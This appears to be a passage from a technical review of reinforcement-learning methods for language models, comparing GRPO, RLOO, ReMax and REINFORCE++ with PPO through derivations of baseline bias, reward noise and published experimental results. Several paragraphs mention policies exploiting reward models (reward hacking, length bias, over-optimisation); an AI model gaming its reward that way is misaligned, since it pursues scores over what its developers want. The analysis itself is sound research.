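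GRPO's separate KL penalty also interacts with its normalisation, because GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$ but leaves the penalty undivided. Maximising $r/\sigma - \beta\,\text{KL}$ is the same as maximising $r - \beta\sigma\,\text{KL}$, so each prompt has an effective coefficient of $\beta\sigma$. In the worked example this is $0.07\beta$ for prompt A and $2.24\beta$ for prompt B. Relative to the reward, the penalty is about thirty times weaker on prompt A, where the reward model scores the answers almost equally. REINFORCE++ with a group baseline has one effective coefficient for the whole batch, $1.58\beta$ in the example. The basic version of REINFORCE++ includes the penalty in the quantity it normalises, so the balance between reward and penalty stays as the user set it.

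The original recipes compare as follows.

| Method | Answers generated per prompt | PPO's clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, moving average | 1 | No | k1 in the reward, whole answer |
| ReMax | 2, one of them only for the baseline | No | k1 in the reward, each token separately |
| RLOO | k, at least 2 | No | k1 in the reward, whole answer |
| GRPO | k, at least 2 | Yes | k3 in the loss |
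| Dr. GRPO | k, at least 2 | Yes | As in GRPO, if used |
| REINFORCE++, batch-wide | 1 or more | Yes | k1 in the reward, from each token to the end |
| REINFORCE++, group baseline | k, at least 2 | Yes | k2 in the loss |

### The robustness claim and its two versions

In April 2025, the title of the REINFORCE++ paper included the phrase "Robustness to Both Prompt and Reward Models". Hu and colleagues argued that using a separate baseline for each prompt makes a policy overfit to easy prompts and exploit the reward model. They instead used the mean reward of the whole batch as the baseline, which they said would "prevent overfitting and instability".

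The REINFORCE++ paper criticised RLOO, GRPO and ReMax, which also have no critic. It therefore claimed that one critic-free method is more robust than others, which leaves open whether dropping the critic makes training more robust than PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues' claim that RLOO is robust to noise is similarly limited, because they compare it on this point with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on its best-scoring answers. Li and colleagues make no such claim for ReMax. They say that reward hacking calls for careful data collection and better training of the reward model.

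By November 2025, the paper's title had become *REINFORCE++: Stabilizing Critic-Free Policy Optimization with Global Normalization*. The group-baseline variant had moved from an appendix to become one of two main methods, and Hu and colleagues recommended it for complex reasoning and tool use. They kept the basic version, which uses one answer per prompt, for general RLHF, where prompt variety matters more.

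The diagnosis changed too. If a baseline for each prompt caused overfitting, the new variant would also overfit. The November paper mainly blames GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and includes a proof that this biases the estimate. That criticism doesn't apply to RLOO, which never divides by a standard deviation, although the paper's introduction says that both RLOO and GRPO do. Hu and colleagues still object that GRPO rewards an answer for being better than others to the same prompt instead of for being good in general, but this is equally true of their own group-baseline variant.

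In the November version, Hu and colleagues claim that REINFORCE++ outperforms PPO in complex tasks with tools. The evidence for this comes only from the group-baseline variant. In the experiments on general RLHF, they compare the basic version with GRPO, RLOO and ReMax, but not with PPO.

Hu and colleagues now make one narrow claim about robustness to reward models and still make a broad one. The narrow claim is that subtracting the group mean makes the method robust to different reward scales, such as 0 and 1 or −1 and 1 for wrong and correct answers. They advise users of the basic version to prefer −1 and 1, but the formulas don't explain this advice. Switching from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles both every answer's distance from the batch mean and the standard deviation, so apart from the KL penalty the normalised advantages are identical. The broad claim is that batch-wide normalisation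 avoids "the reward hacking seen in local normalization methods", which they support by citing a training run in which GRPO's KL divergence rose faster.

The November paper says that a global baseline "prevents overfitting to specific prompts and encourages a more robust policy". Only the basic version has such a baseline, because in the group-baseline variant the batch mean is already zero when the program subtracts it.

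## What the mathematics shows about bias, noise and reward error

Hu and colleagues support batch-wide normalisation with a proof that GRPO's advantage estimate is biased. Their conclusion about GRPO is right, but batch-wide normalisation is also biased. A more important difference is that GRPO scales the updates from different prompts by different amounts.

### The proof that GRPO is biased

The proof considers one prompt. Its $k$ sampled answers earn rewards $r_i = \mu + u_i$, where $\mu$ is the prompt's expected reward and the $u_i$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The true advantage of answer $i$ is then $u_i$. Hu and colleagues call an estimate $A_i$ unbiased if it equals the true advantage when averaged over the other answers in the group:

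$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid u_i] = u_i.$$

GRPO's estimate is $(u_i-\bar u)/D$, where $\bar u$ is the group's average and $D$ its standard deviation. The average includes the answer's own reward, so the numerator comes to $(1-1/k)\,u_i$ on average. The denominator depends on $u_i$ too, because an unusual reward widens the spread of its own group:

$$\mathbb{E}[D^2 \mid u_i] = \frac{(k-1)^2\sigma^2 + (k-1)\,u_i^2}{k^2}.$$

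For the estimate to be unbiased, $1/D$ would have to average $k/(k-1)$ for every value of $u_i$. Hu and colleagues use a Taylor approximation to show that this average varies with $u_i$. A shorter argument (own derivation) is that GRPO's advantage can never exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$, while $u_i$ has no upper limit, so the advantage cannot always equal $u_i$ on average.

The shorter argument also applies to batch-wide normalisation, because its advantages cannot exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$ in a batch of $N$ answers. Hu and colleagues argue that the mean and standard deviation of a large batch converge to constants, which makes their estimate "effectively unbiased". But even in that limit, the true advantage is divided by the batch's standard deviation, so the estimate meets their criterion only if that standard deviation is 1. The basic version of REINFORCE++ also adds the difference between the prompt's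 expected reward and the batch's expected reward to the true advantage.

The criterion is flawed because it compares a quantity in reward points with one that has no units. Doubling every reward doubles $u_i$ but leaves a normalised advantage unchanged. Dr. GRPO also does not meet the criterion, but it differs only by the harmless constant factor $1-1/k$. RLOO meets it exactly because its baseline leaves out the answer's own reward.

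A fairer test would require $\mathbb{E}[A_i\mid u_i] = c\,u_i$ with the same $c$ for every answer and prompt, since a common factor only changes the step size (own derivation). REINFORCE++ with a group baseline comes close to passing in a large batch. GRPO still fails, for two reasons. First, small groups compress large differences. With two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart they are, so an answer one standard deviation above the prompt's expected reward gets 0.68 on average, and an answer three standard deviations above gets 0.997. This effect fades in larger groups. Second, as groups grow, $c$ tends to $1/\sigma$, and $\sigma$ differs between prompts. The published proof covers only one prompt, so this variation does not appear in it.

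### GRPO's weights for easy and hard prompts

The size of the effect is easiest to work out for pass/fail rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Write $g_+$ and $g_-$ for the averages of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over correct and wrong answers. The gradient of the success rate is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-).$$

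Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when $m$ of a group's $k$ answers are correct, GRPO's update is the contrast between its correct and wrong answers times $\sqrt{m(k-m)}/k$. In a very large group, $m/k$ is close to $p$, so the update becomes

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_+ - g_-) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

GRPO therefore multiplies a prompt's true gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This weight is 2 for a prompt the policy solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time. Bay and Yearick point out that this makes GRPO maximise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate. Solving every prompt maximises both, so the choice matters for the order in which the policy learns and for cases where improving on one prompt makes it worse on another.

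These weights assume very large groups. For groups of eight, averaging Bay and Yearick's formula over the possible values of $m$ gives much smaller weights (own calculation).

| Success rate | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of 8 | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 43% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 66% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 92% |

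However rare success is, the weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$, or 2.65 for eight answers. A prompt with a 1% success rate therefore counts 1.4 times as much as one with a 50% success rate, instead of five times as much. Dr. GRPO weights all prompts equally.

Bay and Yearick also estimated the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts at each by Llama 3.1 8B. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. In that run, the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts rose to 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning one could not affect another, and the simulation cannot show whether the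 weighting causes overfitting.

GRPO favours prompts that the policy nearly always solves, so Hu and colleagues' worry that it overfits to easy prompts has some basis here. But GRPO equally favours prompts that the policy nearly always fails.

With pass/fail rewards, GRPO's average update for a prompt points along that prompt's true gradient at any group size $m$, because $m$ affects only the factor multiplying the gradient (own derivation). This is not guaranteed with graded rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses policies that state the probability of an uncertain event and are rewarded for accuracy once the outcome is known. Suppose the event happens 90% of the time, the reward is minus the squared error, and the policy's forecasts cluster around 0.9. Raising a forecast by a small amount $h$ gains about $0.2h$ if the event happens and loses about $1.8h$ if it doesn't. Since $0.9\times0.2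 = 0.1\times1.8$, the two cancel on average and the correct forecast is stable. But all answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, so dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the small gain count as much as the large loss. The policy then gets nine upward updates for every downward update of the same size and becomes overconfident (own illustration of the paper's result).

### How much noise each baseline leaves

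Without the division, the critic-free methods all have the same average update, up to a constant and apart from clipping. Because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero for each prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is an average of covariances (own derivation):

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(R(x,y),\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

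Each covariance compares answers to the same prompt. A policy doesn't control which prompts it gets, so it can raise its overall reward only by giving better answers to them. This undercuts Hu and colleagues' objection that GRPO trains a policy to produce answers that score higher than the others in their group instead of answers that earn a high reward overall. A global baseline changes how noisy the updates are but not their average direction, so the claim that it prevents overfitting doesn't follow from the mathematics and needs experimental evidence.

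To compare the noise, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, start from an identity for any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \text{Var}(r) + (b-\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the spread of rewards among a prompt's answers, which no baseline can remove. The second is the baseline's own error. Let $s^2$ be the average variance of rewards within a prompt and $t^2$ the variance of expected rewards between prompts. The table below gives the mean squared advantages before any scaling. The rows for ReMax and the critic are our own derivations.

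| Baseline | Mean squared error of the baseline | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO with $k$ answers | $s^2/(k-1)$ | $s^2k/(k-1)$ |
| Mean of a large batch | $t^2$ | $s^2+t^2$ |
| ReMax, if the greedy answer's reward misses the prompt's mean by $d$ | $d^2$ | $s^2+d^2$ |
| Critic with $\lambda=1$ and mean squared error $e^2$ | $e^2$ | $s^2+e^2$ |

These are approximations to the noise in the gradient, since they ignore differences in the size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ between answers.

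Let $t^2$ be the variance in rewards between prompts, $s^2$ the variance among answers to the same prompt, and $k$ the number of answers per prompt. A batch mean is a noisier baseline than RLOO's when $t^2$ exceeds $s^2/(k-1)$. RLOO therefore has the advantage when more than $1/k$ of the total reward variance lies between prompts (own derivation), which is 25% for four answers.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) estimated how much of the variance in reward-model scores lies between prompts. The share was 34% to 64% for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, and 45% to 65% for eighteen scoring models on the older HelpSteer set. A group of $k$ answers gives a less noisy baseline than the batch mean when this share exceeds $1/k$, so groups of three or more would do so for all of these models, and pairs only for some. At a share of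 50%, the mean squared advantage is $2s^2$ with a batch mean and $1.33s^2$ with RLOO and four answers, where $s^2$ is the variance within a prompt. However, the estimated shares come from fixed collections of answers and could differ for answers that a policy samples during training.

Neither baseline is the best available. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues show that a mixture of the two has a lower error, with the batch mean (leaving out the current prompt) getting a weight of about

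$$\frac{s^2/(k-1)}{t^2 + s^2/(k-1)}$$

when the batch is large. The weight passes one half exactly where the two baselines are equally noisy. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) arrives at the same kind of mixture.

### More prompts or more answers

The main reason to sample one answer per prompt is that the same number of answers covers more prompts, which the comparison so far leaves out. True gradients differ between prompts, so a batch with fewer prompts represents the whole collection less well. If $G^2$ is the variance of the true gradient between prompts, choosing prompts at random adds $G^2/N$ to the variance of an update from $N$ answers when each has its own prompt, and $kG^2/N$ when there are $k$ answers per prompt.

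Let $F$ be the average squared size of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for one answer. When single-answer gradients are mostly noise, groups give the steadier update if

$$F\left(t^2 - \frac{s^2}{k-1}\right) > (k-1)\,G^2$$

With four answers per prompt and $t^2=s^2$, groups do better if $G^2$ is below 22% of $Fs^2$, where $Fs^2$ is roughly the noise in the gradient from a single answer (own derivation). This seems likely for long answers, because a single sample is a poor estimate of a prompt's true gradient, but the ratio would have to be measured. As $k$ grows, the right-hand side keeps growing while the left-hand side levels off, so very large groups eventually do worse. The calculation also covers only one training step, so it leaves out how seeing a wider range of prompts over a whole run could improve generalisation.

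### Offsets between prompts

Part of $t^2$ comes from real differences in how well the policy handles different prompts, and part from the offset $c(x)$ that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such an offset. Methods that compare answers to the same prompt make the same update for both functions. These methods include RLOO, GRPO, ReMax and Wu and colleagues' own method, which trains on the difference between two answers' rewards.

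PPO is sensitive to a reward offset shared by every answer to a prompt, because its critic has to learn the offset. If the offset adds 10 points and the critic has not yet adjusted, every answer to that prompt looks 10 points better than expected. Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the critic starts from the same weights under both reward functions. Developers who start the critic from a copy of the reward model, as in the summarisation work, may avoid some of the problem, since the copy may already include the offset. The effect also depends on $\lambda$. If the critic's predictions for a prompt are all too low by $c$, the errors cancel between neighbouring tokens, except at the last one. The remaining error adds $\lambda^n c$ to the advantage of a token $n$ places before the end. With $\lambda=1$ it affects every token equally, but with $\lambda=0.95$ it has almost no effect on tokens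 a hundred places before the end (own derivation).

Because a batch mean isn't trained to predict the offset, the offset's variance stays in $t^2$ as noise throughout training. In a large batch, this variance also increases the standard deviation that REINFORCE++ divides by, which shrinks all the advantages by the same factor.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's measurements suggest that offsets are large in practice. Differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variance in human ratings on HelpSteer2 and 26% on HelpSteer. The shares were much higher on both datasets when reward models scored the same answers.

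Yet an offset can contain useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. When they first subtracted each prompt's average score on a separate set of answers, the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, because the raw scores had helped to identify prompts with good answers. This information helps when filtering a dataset, where one can discard prompts, but it doesn't help a policy gradient, because the policy has to answer whatever prompt it receives.

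### Random reward error

Random error increases the spread of rewards within a prompt. If real quality has variance $q^2$ and the error has variance $\tau^2$, then $s^2=q^2+\tau^2$. Error that is drawn afresh each time and averages to zero doesn't change the average update of RLOO, Dr. GRPO, ReMax or a batch mean, but it adds a different amount of noise to each (own derivation). With a batch mean, the mean squared advantage rises by only $\tau^2$, because a large batch averages out the errors in its mean. With RLOO it rises by $\tau^2k/(k-1)$, which is $1.33\tau^2$ for four answers. With ReMax it rises by $2\tau^2$, because the greedy answer's score also contains an error. A batch mean is therefore the least sensitive of these baselines to additional random error, although it starts with more noise when $t^2$ is large.

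GRPO responds differently because the error also affects the standard deviation it divides by. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that this normalisation amplifies noise when rewards are tightly clustered and the error is large compared with real differences in quality. Suppose $\tau=0.1$ for two prompts, and the standard deviation of real quality across answers is 0.02 for the first and 1 for the second. Error then makes up 96% of the variance in the first prompt's rewards and 1% in the second's. GRPO gives both prompts advantages of the same typical size, whereas under Dr. GRPO the first prompt's squared advantages are only about 1% of the second's (own calculation).

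The division protects against the opposite case, in which very large errors on some prompts would dominate the update. Its overall benefit depends on whether noisy prompts tend to have a small or large spread of rewards.

For pass/fail rewards, the natural kind of random error is a wrong verdict. Let the checker accept a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and reject a fraction $\rho^-$ of correct ones, regardless of what the answers look like. The observed success rate is

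$$p' = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p,$$

so its gradient is $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ times the true one. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives this factor for Dr. GRPO. With 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections, the learning signal falls to 70% of its strength. Its direction doesn't change, but a KL penalty of fixed strength now counts for more relative to the reward.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, $\sqrt{p'(1-p')}$. At those error rates and with large groups, the weight of a prompt with a true success rate of 0.5 falls from 2.0 to 1.4, a loss of 30%. The weight of a prompt with a success rate of 0.01 falls from 10.1 to 2.3, a loss of 77% (own calculation). False acceptances make positive rewards less rare on the harder prompt, which raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Wrong verdicts therefore remove most of the extra weight that GRPO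 gives to the hardest prompts.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also analyses errors that affect a whole group at once. Suppose every verdict in a group is reversed with probability $\rho$, all at the same time. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage but not the group's standard deviation, so each response's expected advantage is $1-2\rho$ times the correct one under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO (own derivation).

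### Critics trained on noisy rewards

In PPO, noisy rewards also affect the critic's training. *DVPO* (2025) argues that they increase the variance of the critic's targets, which makes its gradients noisier and can destabilise training. One remedy is to produce several predictions and use the lowest. This steadies the targets, but *DVPO* objects that it discards everything except the worst case. *VRPO* (2025) examines the policy update, where GAE combines the noisy reward with the critic's predictions and gives credit to the wrong tokens. It proposes a stronger critic that can compensate for the errors.

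These arguments concern how to build a critic, and they don't show that a group mean would work better. The mean of a few noisy rewards is noisy too. A critic trained to minimise squared error tends towards the average reward, so random errors cancel over enough data. If the critic effectively pools $m$ earlier answers to similar prompts, random variation contributes about $s^2/m$ to its squared error, compared with $s^2/(k-1)$ for RLOO (own derivation). When $m$ is well above $k-1$, additional random error therefore hurts the group mean more than the critic. The critic loses this advantage if it fits badly or lags behind a fast-changing policy. A $\lambda$ below 1 adds the risk of bias.

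Dropping the critic removes one route by which random reward errors reach the policy, but it also removes a way of averaging those errors over many batches. It therefore does not follow from this argument that dropping the critic generally protects training from such errors.

### Systematic reward error

Suppose the reward model adds $a$ points for every token of an answer's length $L$. By the covariance formula, the average update gains the term

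$$a\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[L],$$

which pushes towards longer answers. RLOO, ReMax and a batch mean all keep this term, and so does an accurate critic with $\lambda=1$. The critic learns to expect the bonus for an answer of average length, but a longer answer still beats its prediction. An unbiased gradient follows the reward it is given, mistakes included (own derivation).

GRPO also keeps the term, and it can give a slight bias as much effect as a severe one. If a prompt's answers are equally good and differ only in length, the reward differences and their standard deviation are both proportional to $a$, so $a$ cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. A bonus of 0.001 points per token then gives practically the same advantages as a bonus of 1 point per token. Under Dr. GRPO or RLOO, the smaller bonus would have a thousandth of the effect. On prompts where real quality varies widely,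 a slight length bias makes little difference under any of these methods (own derivation).

### Which reward errors do harm

Some errors in a reward model have no effect on training, and a few even speed it up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a simplified policy with one prompt, a finite set of answers and exact gradients. In the simplest case, where learning one answer doesn't directly affect the others, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate

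$$\pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer gains when its reward is above average, and it gains faster if it is already likely.

This makes some errors benign. If a bad answer gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's initial average, training generally makes it less likely. Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives also have very little effect for a long time. Such errors can still lower a reward model's measured accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly.

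A reward-model error can help by lowering the reward for a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.82, so the policy's score for the mediocre answer initially rises 89 times as fast as its score for the best one (own calculation). The policy settles on the mediocre answer and then improves very slowly because its answers hardly vary. If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy would move directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

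The same mechanism makes some reward errors harmful without causing reward hacking. A bad answer that wrongly gets a middling score can slow the policy's improvement for a long time, even if the best answer still scores higher.

To test whether this helps in practice, Shang and colleagues designed an accuracy measure that ignores misranked answers scoring below the policy's average. They trained four language models of up to 3 billion parameters with RLOO, using 13 reward models and a separate one as the gold reward. The new measure usually predicted the rise in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so the theory explains only a small part of what makes a reward model useful.

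*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning speed also depends on how widely a reward model's scores are spread, which accuracy does not measure. If the answers a policy is likely to produce get nearly equal scores, the gradient is small and learning is slow, even if every ranking is correct. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the rewards to the power of $-1/3$, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with a much less accurate one whose scores are more spread out.

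The variance in this result is $s^2$, which also appeared above as a source of noise. It can play both roles because differences in reward carry both signal and noise. Razin and colleagues show that too little variance makes learning slow, but this doesn't imply that more variance always makes it fast. Adding random error to the rewards raises $s^2$ but adds no information about which answers are better.

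Both theories assume exact gradients, so they give no basis for ranking RLOO, a batch mean and PPO's critic, which differ in how they estimate the gradient from samples. They do apply to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. With one prompt and very large groups, the policy follows the same path with or without the division, but the division makes it move faster where rewards hardly vary, which could shorten the stall at a mediocre answer (own derivation). Small groups gain much less. If the best answer has a probability of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain it, and the other groups provide no direct evidence that it is better.

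## Comparisons on reward models trained from human preferences

The experimental case against PPO on learned reward models starts with a 2024 study by Ahmadian and colleagues, which applied RLOO to language models. They trained Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, on Reddit posts with summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama on the dialogues. Within each setting, every method that needed a reward model used the same one. GPT-4 then judged each policy's answers to 1,000 unseen prompts against existing answers, which were the reference summaries for posts and the human-preferred answers for dialogues.

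The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

| Method | Answers sampled per prompt | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
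| DPO | None | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, trains the policy directly on the pairs of answers that people compared, without a separate reward model.

RLOO with four answers per prompt beat PPO's win rates by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points (own calculation), so the choice of test prompts can't explain gaps this large. But RLOO also learned from more data, because it generated four answers for every one of PPO's over the same number of training steps. REINFORCE with a moving average, which sampled one answer per prompt as PPO did, had smaller leads of 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

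### How much of the gap comes from the critic

The vanilla policy gradient in the table is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and without clipping or the probability ratio. It still trains a critic, a network that predicts the reward from a partial answer, but uses it only as a baseline. This lets us split RLOO's lead over PPO into three steps (own calculation).

| Change | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
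|---|---|---|---|
| From PPO to vanilla policy gradient, which keeps a critic | +2.8 | +7.2 | +20.3 |
| From the critic to a moving average | +0.3 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| From a moving average to RLOO with four answers | +7.2 | +5.8 | +8.8 |
| Total | +10.3 | +14.5 | +32.1 |

Replacing the critic with a running average accounts for at most 3 points of the gap, not much more than the sampling error. On the Llama dialogues, nearly two thirds of the gap appears before the critic is removed. The last step both improves the baseline and gives the policy four times as many answers to train on, so the table can't separate the two effects.

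PPO does much worse than a method that also has a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues ran separate tests of $\lambda$ and clipping on the Llama dialogues. They trained PPO with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the training reward rose with every increase. Clipping rarely took effect, and switching it off if anything helped slightly. The most likely cause of the gap is therefore $\lambda$, provided the PPO runs in the main comparison used a value below 1, which the paper does not report.

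The $\lambda$ test suggests that the critic in this experiment was so inaccurate that the bias it introduced at lower values of $\lambda$ outweighed the reduction in noise. A better critic might have changed the result. The test also compared rewards from the training reward model, not GPT-4's judgements.

To support their view that language-model training involves little noise, Ahmadian and colleagues measured how the fine-tuned Llama distributes probability over possible next tokens. After the first token of an answer, about 60% of the probability went to the most likely token and over 90% to the top 16. This supports their point that the policy concentrates its probability on a tiny part of its vocabulary at each step, but it is weaker evidence that whole answers vary little. If each token has a 40% chance of differing from the most likely one, a 60-token answer contains about 24 such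 differences (own calculation), and any of them can change the text that follows.

### Was PPO well tuned?

PPO's answers in the Llama dialogues were strangely short, averaging 16.5 tokens, against 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient, 47.2 for REINFORCE with a moving average, 53 to 62 for RLOO and RAFT, and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 judged which dialogue answer was more helpful, and an answer of a dozen words will seldom win that comparison. For summaries, the instructions called for precise and concise text, and PPO trailed by much less.

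PPO's short answers don't appear to be reward hacking, because PPO also got a lower reward on test prompts than the vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE and RLOO. It therefore did worse at the task it was directly trained on. An unsuitable setting or a poor critic could explain this, but the results don't show which was responsible.

Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, but they settled on the same rate for all methods, so the extra attempt did not give RLOO an advantage. Every method took two gradient steps per batch. The study's appendix does not give PPO's clipping range or the critic's learning rate and starting weights. Starting the critic from the reward model, as in the earlier summarisation work, could make a large difference in a run of a few hundred steps.

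Two other weaknesses of the study are less likely to have favoured RLOO. First, for each method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that the training reward model scored highest on the test prompts. This could select a policy that had begun to exploit the reward model, but the risk was greater for RLOO because it raised the reward further. Second, the researchers did not check GPT-4's verdicts against people's, although GPT-4 was independent of the reward model and so served as a rough gold reward. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human judgements and say that they did not study over-optimisation.

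The usual evidence that PPO does better when well tuned is *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024). They compared PPO with DPO and two other methods that learn from ranked answers, but not with RLOO, ReMax or any other form of REINFORCE. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same Anthropic dialogues and scored its answers with a reward model that wasn't used in training. They also trained a 34-billion-parameter model to write programs, with rewards from test cases. Starting from a basic version of PPO with batches of 64, they added three techniques one after another.

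| Version | Dialogue, separate reward model | Introductory programming problems solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in a batch, much as REINFORCE++ does, but with a critic. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, which loosens the KL penalty over time.

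On programming, these techniques turned a harmful training run into a useful one. On dialogue they hardly mattered, since basic PPO already achieved almost all of the gain, so their absence does not explain PPO's poor dialogue results in the RLOO study. Other differences between the studies might explain those results. Xu and colleagues used a policy learning rate ten times as high, normalised the critic's targets, and began from a newer model. They also fixed $\lambda$ at 1, so their success with PPO agrees with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding about $\lambda$ and suggests that a critic used only as a baseline can work well.

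DPO links the two studies indirectly, because both tested it on the Anthropic dialogues and used GPT-4 to compare model outputs with the answers people had preferred. In Xu and colleagues' test, PPO won 57 of 100 comparisons and DPO won 55, with 21 ties each, so PPO led by 2 points if a tie counts as half a win. In the RLOO study, RLOO with four answers beat DPO by 2.2 points on Llama, while PPO trailed DPO by 29.9. If DPO performed about equally well in both studies, the tuned PPO was roughly as good as RLOO (own calculation). This inference is fragile because the base models and training details differed and 100 prompts allow a large sampling error. Still, it suggests that PPO did unusually poorly in the RLOO study.

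Xu and colleagues also compared PPO and DPO directly. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five (own calculation). Human judges gave PPO a somewhat larger lead, with 45% wins and 29% losses. They gave the same verdict as GPT-4 (win, loss or tie) on only 60% of the comparisons. Differences of a few points between methods judged by GPT-4 therefore deserve little weight in either study.

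### A comparison at 70 billion parameters

Undertuning is a less convincing explanation for a later result from NVIDIA. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with DPO, PPO, and REINFORCE. Their version of REINFORCE was RLOO, since it used a leave-one-out baseline, with four answers per prompt. PPO and REINFORCE used the same prompt set and the same reward model, which was built from Llama 3.1 70B.

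The evaluation used three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and a GPT-4 model grades the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 fairly simple instructions and measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length. Arena-Hard measures wins against an older version of GPT-4 on 500 difficult requests from real users, more than half of them about programming.

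| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Average answer, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, best of three variants on MT-Bench | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, leave-one-out baseline | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

REINFORCE gained almost 30 points on Arena-Hard. PPO gained 3, which is about the size of the benchmark's margin of error.

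REINFORCE's answers were 19% longer than PPO's, which could account for some of the gap on Arena-Hard, since judges such as GPT-4 tend to favour longer answers. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, REINFORCE still led by 13.8 points, nearly six times the combined standard error of the two scores (own calculation). Wang and colleagues caution that the judge may be too weak to assess models at this level. They did not collect human judgements of the trained policies.

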